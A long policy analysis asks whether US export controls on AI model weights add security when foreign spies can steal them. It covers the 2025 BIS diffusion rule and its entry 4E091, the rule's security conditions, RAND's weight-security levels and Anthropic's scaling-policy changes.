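# Do export controls on AI model weights add security if spies can steal the weights?

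## The dispute and the terms it needs

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before listed goods, software or technology go abroad or reach foreign persons. Governments have long applied them to weapons, machine tools and computer chips. In the mid-2020s US officials began to extend them to model weights, the file of numbers that makes a trained AI model work. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian technology with military uses, announced a licence requirement for the most advanced weights. President Trump scrapped the rule containing that requirement in May 2025 (Chatham House, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026). In June 2026 BIS used export law again when it ordered the company Anthropic to shut foreign nationals out of two of its models.

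Critics of export controls on AI model weights have objected from the start that foreign intelligence services, which are among the recipients Washington most wants to exclude, can steal the weights. Whether a licence requirement still adds security depends on what the weight file is, how many copies exist and how a copy gets out.

### What model weights are

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US policy research organisation RAND, defines them as all the learnable parameters that a developer derives by training on massive datasets. They hold most of the value of the developer's spending on data, computing power and research. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without the training data or the developer's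 consent.

Having a model's weights is different from having access to the model. A customer who uses it through a website sees only its outputs, and the developer can close the account. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that someone who holds the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor.

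A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that "an AI model is just a large file of numbers on a server." When Anthropic's current model was Claude 2, VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* described the company's weights as a terabyte-sized file, which would fit on a portable drive. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft. The owner also can't recall the copy. Whoever holds the file needs only chips and electricity to use it, whereas a foreign buyer of a jet engine has to go back to the seller for spare parts. But a stolen copy becomes outdated as the developer trains successors. Aschenbrenner accepted in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind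 it would do little for China, and worried instead about the theft of future models.

A later RAND report says that a developer can centralise model weights and secure them, whereas the techniques behind AI progress are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. But developers have commercial reasons to run a model in many data centres, each of which needs the weights. Serving millions of users takes more chips than one building holds, users get faster answers from a nearby data centre, and some customers insist that their data stay in their own country. Aschenbrenner expects the fleets of machines that serve users to grow much larger than the clusters that train models, and fears that developers will guard these fleets less well. In this report, a home site is the developer's own facility, which holds the original weights, and a host site is a facility abroad that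 holds a further copy.

### What counts as an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers any actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner, even without a sale. A developer that uploads weights from California to its own servers in Ireland has therefore exported them. Sending the weights on from Ireland to Singapore is a reexport, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) described as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. If the weights stay in Ireland but pass to a new user or a new use, that is an in-country transfer. Moving weights from California to Texas is not an export, a reexport, or an in-country transfer.

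Releasing controlled technology within the United States can also count as an export. If a company releases it to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country of nationality, known as a deemed export. Citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. The category matters a great deal to AI companies because up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* That figure overstates how many of them a deemed-export rule would normally cover, because many foreign-born engineers hold green cards or US passports.

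Deemed-export rules cover technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs, so it matters how officials classify a model. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that models can fall under either software or technology, and that many states are unclear about how the existing categories apply. BIS classified advanced weights as technology in 2025, when it added them to its control list as entry 4E091.

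Published weights are not subject to these export controls. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, unclassified technology or software stops being controlled once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it further, for instance on an open website. There are exceptions for some encryption software and for files that produce firearms, but none for AI. The rule exists partly because a licence can hardly keep a file from a foreign government that can download it, and partly to leave research and public debate alone. The developer therefore decides whether the controls can apply. Meta or any other company needs no licence for an open-weight model, whose weights it posts for anyone to use, but may need one for a closed-weight model, whose weights it keeps. A developer can also share weights with a few vetted researchers, which NTIA, another Commerce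 Department agency, lists among the degrees of openness. Weights shared this way do not count as published if the researchers may not pass them on.

### Five routes out

Most people picture the weights being stolen by intrusion, in which hackers break into the developer's systems and copy the file out. Legally, this is also a transmission out of the United States, so the hacker has made an unlicensed export as well as breaking in. A prosecutor can add that charge, but it does nothing to stop someone who works for a hostile state and never travels.

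In insider theft, the person who copies the file already has access to it. A licence requirement offers some protection here through deemed exports, because the developer would need permission before giving certain foreign employees access to controlled weights and would have to know who has access. Just Security describes the technology control plans that universities and defence firms already use for this purpose, which include access logs, personnel screening and physical security. But the requirement depends on nationality, so the developer needs no licence to give access to a US citizen whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited.

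Weights can also leak from a lawfully transferred copy, which the developer knowingly placed with a cloud company, a partner or a government abroad. The host's staff may take it, the host government may demand it, or hackers may break into the host's network. This report counts theft at a host site as part of this route rather than as intrusion, because the weights would not have been there without the transfer. A licence requirement directly affects this route because BIS can refuse the transfer or allow it on security conditions, which are protective measures that the holder must take.

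In distillation, a rival sends a model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers abilities without copying the weights, so a control on weights does not cover it. To restrict distillation, a government would have to control access to the model or its outputs. Just Security treats outputs as a separate problem that persists whatever happens to weights.

Weights can also spread through publication, when the developer makes them available to everyone. A licence requirement that exempts published models does not restrict publication and may encourage it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the 2025 exemption gave countries other than the closest US allies a reason to favour open models.

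### The theft objection

A licence requirement restrains companies that want to keep doing business in the United States, because they will apply before sending weights abroad and accept a refusal. A foreign intelligence service, the recipient that matters most, will not apply. It needs to steal the weights only once, from whichever site is easiest to breach. That may well be the developer's own network in California, where an export licence imposes no security conditions. In that case, strict rules for a data centre in the Gulf add little security, because a capable thief can take the same file from California. Meanwhile, companies that comply face delays, lost customers and restrictions on their own engineers.

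Published sources mostly make only parts of this argument. Aschenbrenner states the premise when he writes that all the money and industrial effort the United States puts into AI is worthless if China or others can simply steal the weights. He holds that only government help could bring security up to the level needed. However, he calls the export controls on chips prescient, and he does not discuss licences for weights.

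Others argue against licensing itself. When the Biden administration was considering controls on closed models in 2024, Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center told Axios that they were unlikely to give the United States the hoped-for advantage over China, because it would be too difficult for officials to track where the software went. Brockmann, who wants clearer and stronger controls, largely agrees about the difficulty, since transfers of models are almost always intangible and authorities need audits and digital forensics to detect violations. CEPA's *Curbing Code* reports that the Center for Data Innovation draws a parallel with US controls on encryption software, which the Clinton administration loosened in 1996 after they had hurt American firms with little sign of meeting their goals. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urged policymakers to abandon export controls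 that fail in their aims and impose serious unintended costs.

Graylin and Rosenwasser reach a similar conclusion from a different premise. They argue that denying others access cannot keep the United States ahead because Chinese laboratories already offer open models at or near the frontier. If they are right, perfectly securing American weights would not change much either, so their argument weakens the case for spending on security as much as the case for export licences.

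### The custody argument

Defenders of weight controls reply that the rules are meant to bind those who hold the weights, not spies. Rules on storing explosives work the same way. They require quarries and dealers to keep explosives in locked stores, so that burglars find fewer of them and have more trouble getting in. Weight controls govern how many copies exist, in which countries, and how well holders must guard them.

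The US government made this case when it announced the 2025 rule, so theft was part of the rationale from the beginning. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented security standards as a way to let developers store and use closed weights around the world while helping to prevent illicit access. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) described an exchange in which foreign entities willing to accept safety and security measures would get advanced models and large chip clusters.

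The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, added a reason related to chips. Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* called weight theft a potential "compute shortcut". Chip controls make it slow and expensive for a rival to train a frontier model, but a rival that steals the weights needs chips only to run it. On this view, a government that restricts chips but lets weights travel to poorly guarded sites undercuts its own policy.

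The argument does not depend on perfect security either. Defences that a top intelligence service would get through may still stop a criminal group or a middling state. The forum essay *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues more generally that security matters even where the best cyber operations would still succeed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for facilities that would protect running models even against the most advanced states.

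Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, published *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* the day after the rule came out, and explained that the rule's main lever was computing power. A podcast recorded a day later, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), covers weights and gives the most useful statement of the custody argument, along with its limits. Egan, of the Center for a New American Security, called the security rules a really big part of the controls, given how much covert effort China puts into catching up. Heim agreed that standards abroad should be high, but he pointed out that the framework did not touch domestic issues, that companies train and run most models inside the United States, and that he knew of no equivalent requirement for weights there. He added that thieves usually take data by hacking rather than by entering a building.

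Heim's point narrows the disagreement considerably. Neither side can claim that an export licence stops an intrusion at the home site. They dispute how much of the danger lies elsewhere, which depends on the attacker. Closing a foreign host site only removes a convenience for an attacker who can already get into the developer's own network. But if an attacker can't do that and has friends among the host's staff or influence over the host's government, the foreign copy may be the only one within reach, and refusing the licence takes it away. Aschenbrenner is hard to place entirely on one side. He wants the machines that serve users guarded as heavily as those that train models, and his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast covered the dangers of moving clusters to the Middle East.

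### Three questions for each case

These arguments are easier to judge against actual events. For each event, we can ask how the weights or the model's abilities got out, whether a control on weights would have applied to that step, and whether it would have changed the outcome.

An export control can apply to a transfer of weights without adding security. A hacker who sends weights from a server in California to Beijing has made an export, so the control applies, but it does not stop the theft. If a developer asks to store weights in a badly guarded data centre abroad and BIS refuses, the control does add security, because there is one fewer copy to steal. The control never applies to distillation, which trains a new model on the original model's outputs without copying its weights.

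Whether a control applied is often a hypothetical question, because the 2025 requirement had so little time to work. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* gave the rule's effective date as 15 May 2025, and the Trump administration scrapped it that same month. Most cases therefore require assuming that a similar rule was in force and asking what the developer, the host and the thief would have done. The effect of the rule also depends on the alternatives to theft from the host. If the same weights could have been stolen from the home site, or a rival could have gained similar abilities through distillation, a licence refusal might have worked as intended without changing what the rival obtained.

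## The 2025 US rule that put model weights under licence

On 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which gave model weights their own entry on the US control list. The rule dealt mostly with chips. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and capped the number that most countries outside a group of allies could receive. A shorter part applied a similar scheme to weights. The rule took legal effect on 13 January, but exporters had until 15 May to comply, so some accounts, including Rhodium Group's, give 15 May as its start date. The security measures for stored weights were not due until 15 January 2026.

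BIS never enforced any of this, so a judgement of the rule has to rest on its design.

### What entry 4E091 covered

Entry 4E091 covered the parameters of advanced AI models, meaning any values learned during training. A model counted as advanced if its developer had used 10^26 or more computing operations to train it. An operation is a single arithmetical step, such as a multiplication. A leading AI chip of 2024 completed roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, so 30,000 of them would need a little over three months to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

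BIS used training computation as a stand-in for ability because researchers had found that, for a given design, models trained with more of it perform better. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because developers had already stored the weights of smaller models around the world and foreign companies offered similar ones, so licensing them would have achieved nothing. Government experts expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS accepted that better measures of ability might emerge, but a developer who trains more efficiently can already build an equally able model that stays below the threshold.

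Developers needed no licence for published weights. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being, since independent researchers can test them and small firms can build products on them. It knew of no open model above the threshold. A company could also fine-tune an open model and keep the result closed without a licence, if the extra training stayed within 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computing needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

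The entry also left out closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal them when something better was free to download. The threshold could therefore rise as open models improved. If matching the best open model took 4 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would need no licence, although it would be well above the original threshold.

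However, this exclusion compares computing rather than ability. If an open-model laboratory reaches the frontier with unusually little computing, then on a literal reading the entry still covers closed models that used more computing but are no better. If Graylin and Rosenwasser are right that Chinese open models are at or near the frontier, only a narrow range of models fits BIS's purpose, those clearly ahead of anything a thief could download.

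BIS extended the entry to weights that companies train abroad on US-controlled chips. US export controls already cover some foreign goods made with American technology or equipment, and BIS applied the same idea to weights by treating the data centre as the factory. A Brazilian developer that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in São Paulo would have needed permission to send the weights to a partner in Chile, even if it had later fine-tuned the model on other chips. A Chinese laboratory that trained on American chips would also have needed a licence, though it would have had little reason to apply.

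### How BIS argued from theft

BIS began its account of why the spread of advanced models affects national security with theft. It argued that exporting the models to any destination raises the risk of theft or of diversion, in which an approved recipient passes the item to a forbidden one. BIS held that some risk remains even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. Once malicious actors have taken the weights, the file "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously." A single lapse might be irreversible, because a terrorist group with the weights could keep the model's full abilities permanently. Like the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, BIS also argued that a rival without the weights needs thousands of advanced chips to train its own model.

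BIS was willing to let companies store some model weights abroad. American developers might need to do so to serve foreign customers well, and BIS considered their lead over foreign competitors a security interest in itself. Its stated aim was therefore for companies to store the most advanced US weights abroad only under stringent security conditions. It also wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of models before the weights spread.

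This argument about the number of copies is sound, but how much each further copy adds to the danger depends on how hard it is to steal the original in California. On that point, BIS said only that developers hold their most advanced closed models closely. Its evidence of diversion was that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and it inferred that the risk with weights was even greater. The chip cases show that buyers go through third countries to get round controls, but they are a poor guide to the theft of a file, because a hacker doesn't need a seller or a front company.

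### Who could hold the weights abroad

BIS required a licence for every export, reexport and in-country transfer of 4E091 weights, to every destination. The rule's introduction announced a presumption of denial for every application involving weights, meaning that officials would refuse unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise. However, the binding text applies the presumption only to recipients that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, outside the United States and 18 allied destinations: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose these places because their governments had taken steps against diversion and it expected firms there to use AI in ways that served shared interests.

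Companies from the 19 listed places would mostly not have had to apply for a licence. A licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let them receive weights at home and in any other country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo, such as China. The facility that stored the weights had to meet set security standards. One passage of the rule describes these standards as a safeguard for riskier destinations, while another makes them a condition of using the exception anywhere, including London. The second reading fits the binding text better.

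The exception depended more on who ran the host site than on where it was. Microsoft could have kept a controlled model in its own data centre in Abu Dhabi without a licence, if the site met the standards. An Emirati company with an equally secure site there would have had to apply for a licence and expect a refusal. A separate BIS scheme let vetted data centres, known as validated end users, obtain large numbers of chips, but even they could store controlled weights only in a listed country or in a facility owned or operated by a company from one.

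BIS could still have granted the Emirati firm an individual licence. But although BIS advertised access in return for security, the rule offered companies outside the list that exchange for chips and largely withheld it for weights.

The security argument for basing the rule on ownership is that Washington can fine an American parent company or cut off its exports, so the company has much to lose from a careless subsidiary. Ownership offers less protection against a host government that pressures local staff or sends police into the building. This issue came up again with the later chip licences for Gulf data centres.

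### The security conditions

The standards come from Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations, a list of 19 paragraphs that BIS wrote for validated data centres. Most deal with ownership, chip transfers, forbidden uses and reporting. Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 also applied to any facility that stored weights under the licence exception, whether or not BIS had validated it.

Paragraph 14 covers the building and its networks. Operators had to follow NIST 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, at the level the government expects of cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. They had to give weights and secret training techniques the highest confidentiality rating, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to their compliance every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours, or sensors had to monitor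 the perimeter, with a response time of 15 minutes. Operators also needed ways to detect hardware and software tampering, as well as a procedure to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

Paragraph 15 required operators to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used, log how people used the system and follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI securely. For every interface through which someone might reach the weights, directly or indirectly, operators also had to work out the rate of data output its legitimate purpose required and cap it at that rate. If someone could extract the weights within six months at the permitted rate, the interface could offer only a narrow, well-defined API, through which customers' software sends requests and receives answers.

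Under the six-month test, the threshold for a model the size of Claude 2, whose weights take up roughly a terabyte, would have been about 63 kilobytes a second, the rate at which copying them out takes six months. A chatbot sends text at that rate when a few hundred people use it simultaneously, so almost any commercial service would have needed the narrow API. A thief confined to a slower interface would need more than six months to copy the weights, which gives the operator time to notice, and the model would be older by the time the copy was complete. The caps do nothing against an administrator who walks out with a drive or a hacker who opens an unmonitored channel.

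Paragraph 18 required operators to vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems, and to have a programme for detecting insider threats. Operators could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country, and they had to scrutinise more closely anyone who had worked for a company from those countries. These checks are based on past employment rather than nationality, so they would flag an American who once worked for a Chinese ministry, but would be less likely to flag one whom Chinese intelligence had secretly recruited.

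Together, the measures would have made it much harder for criminals and opportunistic employees to steal from a host site. BIS prescribed precautions but didn't specify what kind of attacker a site had to withstand, so an operator could have complied fully without knowing whether its site could keep out a leading intelligence service.

### The same weights at home

None of these conditions applied to a developer that trained a model in Texas and kept the weights there. They applied to weights stored abroad under the exception and to data centres that wanted validated status. BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the regulation of exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A general duty to guard weights inside the United States might therefore have needed a different law.

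This gave developers an incentive to keep new copies of the weights in the United States. A developer that wanted to serve more European users could place a copy in London, where the security conditions applied, or in another American data centre, where they did not. Choosing the American site would have meant fewer copies abroad but the same total, and the new copy might have had weaker protection than one in London.

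BIS also gave up most of its control over insiders at the home site. The rule exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the 19 listed places from the deemed-export requirement. BIS's introduction to the rule describes the exemption as covering anyone such companies employ, but the binding text limits it to permanent regular staff, so a contractor or visiting researcher might still have needed a licence. The exemption spared laboratories a great deal of disruption, but it also removed the main way the rule could have affected who handled weights in California. BIS took the opposite approach in its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

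BIS also placed no new restrictions on remote access to models through applications and APIs. It presented this as a strength of the rule, because people everywhere could use the best models while the weights stayed in a few guarded places. Because the rule left this access open, it did nothing about distillation.

The table shows what the rule required for a closed model above the threshold, and for the same model after its developer published it.

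| Where the weights are, or who uses them | What the rule required |
|---|---|
| Developer's own servers in the United States | No licence and no security conditions |
| Permanent foreign employee of a US developer | No licence |
| Facility abroad of a company from a listed place, outside embargoed countries and Macau | No licence if the facility met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 |
| Company from any other country | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
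| Any facility in China, Macau or another embargoed country | Licence, with no exception available |
| Customer who uses the model through an API | Nothing new |
| Anyone, after the developer publishes the weights | Nothing |

The rule's text supports Heim's point that the rule could have helped only against thieves able to get into a foreign site but not the home site. That group could be large, as it includes criminals, employees of foreign hosts, and governments with power over a building on their own soil.

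### Criticism of the rule

Public complaints about the rule centred on chips and on its ranking of countries. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that Nvidia and other companies had opposed the rule from the day it was announced. Under the Trump administration, BIS criticised the rule as "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to hold back American innovation, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS also said the rule harmed diplomatic relations by reducing dozens of countries to "second-tier status", according to the research firm Kharon.

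The diplomatic complaint applies to weights as much as to chips. Poland is a NATO ally, but a Polish company would have faced a presumption of denial however well it guarded its servers. The complaint about complexity is weaker against the weight control alone, because that control affected only a handful of developers and didn't require a licence for most of the companies likely to host their models.

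One legal objection to licensing weights concerns free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. The 2025 rule avoided the hardest free speech conflict by not restricting publication. Supplement No. 10 ends by stating that nothing in it prevents a developer from intentionally publishing weights, data or code.

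That freedom weakened security. If BIS had refused to let a developer store a model with an Indian company in Mumbai, the developer could still have posted the same weights on a public website the next day. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and argues that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. BIS was relying on commercial interest to keep the best American models closed. This was reasonable in early 2025, because the leading US laboratories sold access to their models and so had a strong incentive to keep the weights private.

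### From non-enforcement to removal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS's accompanying guidance concerned chips, including Huawei's, and did not replace the weight control.

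Entry 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, however, because a press release can't repeal a regulation. BIS sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the framework on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, about the legal standing of the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on 12 May, found that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect, although the department acted as if it were not. The department argued that it was exercising its discretion over enforcement. GAO disagreed, because refusing to enforce the rule at all removed the rights and duties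 of everyone it covered. GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to assess their exposure, because the government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute and a later administration might take a different view. A company that had sent 4E091 weights to an unlisted firm in the summer of 2025 could argue that it had relied on the press release, but that defence might not succeed.

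The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the diffusion rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly restricts overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS says there that the diffusion rule was never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal, in force since 19 November 2026, removed entry 4E091, though BIS kept some of the chip provisions. The entry had been on the control list for 22 months, including in June 2026, when BIS issued its order to Anthropic.

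### What evidence of an effect could exist

No company had to apply for a weights licence before 15 May 2025, and by then BIS had told its staff not to enforce the requirement. So there is no record of enforced refusals to study, and no host sites had to meet the standards. Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 fell due later still, eight months after the announcement. BIS had forecast that the whole rule would bring in about 800 additional submissions, but that figure covers chips as well as weights.

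The rule may still have influenced companies that expected to comply. Between January and May 2025, a developer might have dropped a plan to store weights with a foreign partner, or a cloud company might have begun to upgrade a site. After May, a cautious legal department might have kept following the rule because of the risk Pillsbury described. Contracts, security budgets and the comments companies filed with BIS could reveal such decisions. But it would be hard to attribute them to the rule, because developers had their own reasons to fear theft and were improving their security anyway.

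A lack of reported thefts from foreign sites since 2025 would not settle the matter in either direction. Thefts can go unnoticed, and victims who do notice may keep quiet. Even if no thefts occurred, the foreign copies might have been safe enough without the rule, or thieves might just have found it easier to steal the weights elsewhere.

A survey of host sites would be more informative. Researchers could count the foreign facilities that held weights above the threshold in January 2026 and check how many already met the requirements in the three paragraphs. If the large American cloud companies ran nearly all of them to that standard, enforcing the rule would have changed little at existing sites and would mainly have kept weights away from companies outside the list. If many sites fell short, enforcement would have closed real gaps. Developers and cloud companies hold most of the information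 the survey would need.

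## What it takes to stop a state from stealing weights, and who requires it

The theft objection assumes that a capable intelligence service can steal weights from the developer's network. The most detailed public evidence of this is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues. They studied what a developer would have to do to protect its weights from attackers of different strengths, and did not address government policy. Critics of weight licensing can still cite their most pessimistic finding, that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states.

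### How RAND judged what attackers can do

The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations and two specialists in insider threats. They also searched academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and the press.

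RAND researchers sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, from hobbyists to the top state agencies. They also listed 38 methods that could help someone reach the weights, in nine categories that include software flaws, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, physical entry and the recruitment or blackmail of staff. They included a method if they found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts attested to secret cases. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the methods somewhere. The list includes distillation, so RAND counts slightly more than copying the file as theft.

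The experts then helped to score how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score is an estimate of the chance that a single operation would get one useful step closer to the weights, not the chance that it would steal them. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with ordinary protection. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the published numbers are a rough centre of opinion. Readers can't work out from them how likely China is to steal a particular model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

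The scores may also understate the danger. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that has already paid to develop an attack can reuse it cheaply. It can also keep trying. If ten independent operations each had a one in ten chance of success, there would be about a 65 percent chance that at least one would succeed.

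The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals, and they agreed that insiders are a serious risk. They disagreed most about states. Some thought that measures designed to stop organised crime would be enough against everyone, while others thought that no system could ever significantly hinder a top state's best operations. Critics who say that spies can simply steal the weights are therefore taking one side of a dispute among specialists, although RAND's position is close to theirs.

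### The five security levels

RAND defined a security level for each class of attacker. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products, multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
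| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights, software through which staff can use weights but not easily copy them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that protect weights while in use, four independent layers |
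| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

The researchers generally placed each protection at the lowest level where attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. A developer can't make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another. For example, excellent network security doesn't stop a foreign service from recruiting an administrator.

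SL4 and SL5 both cover attacks by states, but they differ in how much the state wants a particular file. The leading states can run more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 should withstand. They reserve the operations at SL5 for a handful of targets. A frontier model might well be one of those targets, but a state can't put the same effort into every site that holds a copy. Even for SL5, RAND said only that a system could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations.

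The experts also disagreed about individual measures. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or impractical. They were just as divided over limits on how fast data can leave a system, which BIS later included in Supplement No. 10. Some thought these limits would be extremely useful and burden legitimate users little, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt normal service.

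Supplement No. 10 maps roughly onto RAND's scale. The government cloud standard it used is on RAND's list for SL4, while its dedicated devices and insider-threat programme are on the list for SL3. It did not require four independent layers of security. A site that met BIS's conditions could probably have stopped most criminals and some state operations, but not a state's top-priority operation.

RAND's findings also support the custody argument. One attack method it lists is finding an additional, less secure copy of the data, which it warns can undo otherwise comprehensive security. One of its urgent recommendations is to centralise all copies on a limited number of controlled and monitored systems. RAND mostly assumed that a foreign state would try to steal weights in secret. It expected companies to have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power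 against targets on their own soil. A host site can face that problem however good its security is.

### The cost of the top level

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues considered SL5 impossible because off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice were not enough to reach it, and some of the necessary equipment did not exist. They suggested that developing and installing the critical measures might take about five years, and doubted that this would happen unless someone actively asked for it. Developers could take most of the urgent steps, such as cutting the number of people with access and starting insider-threat programmes, within about a year. Frontier developers had not yet taken all of these steps when the RAND study came out.

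RAND mainly estimates time and lost productivity, not financial cost. Members of the RAND team give a cost figure in an essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The essay proposes a national programme over two to three years, beginning with small prototype facilities that would run models but not train them. The government would then build and own full-scale SL5 data centres and operate them with private partners, much as it runs its national laboratories. The essay estimates that these data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars but gives no breakdown, so the figure is only a rough guide.

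Engineers now have more guidance than they did in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on US government standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence and for equipment that might leak signals. But the standard protects weights only if someone builds to it, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still counts protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects that developers could make some improvements fairly quickly, but that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years.

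A state that failed to get the weights could still steal the methods used to make them, which are harder to contain than a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the five-level approach to these methods. They are valuable because better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But a rival that stole them would still have to train its own model.

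### What developers promised, and what they changed

In its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. The policy's ASL-3 standard was written for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It required protection against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that attack widely without singling out a target, but not against states that target Anthropic specifically.

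Anthropic narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, shortly before first applying it to a model. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the change excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The company reasoned that a would-be bioterrorist was more likely to get an unguarded model by tricking the public version than by stealing weights, and that few employees could steal them.

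That reasoning suits terrorism, where the danger grows with the number of people who have the model, but not theft by a rival state, which needs only one employee and one copy. There is also some doubt about whether the exclusion covers cloud companies' staff. Anthropic runs its models partly on Amazon and Google hardware, and the 2025 policy defined a sophisticated insider by access to systems that process weights. On a broad reading, that includes a cloud company's technicians as well as the few people authorised to handle the weights. The same question would arise at any host site abroad.

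On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic now argues that a developer that pauses alone would fall behind, leaving less careful companies to set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

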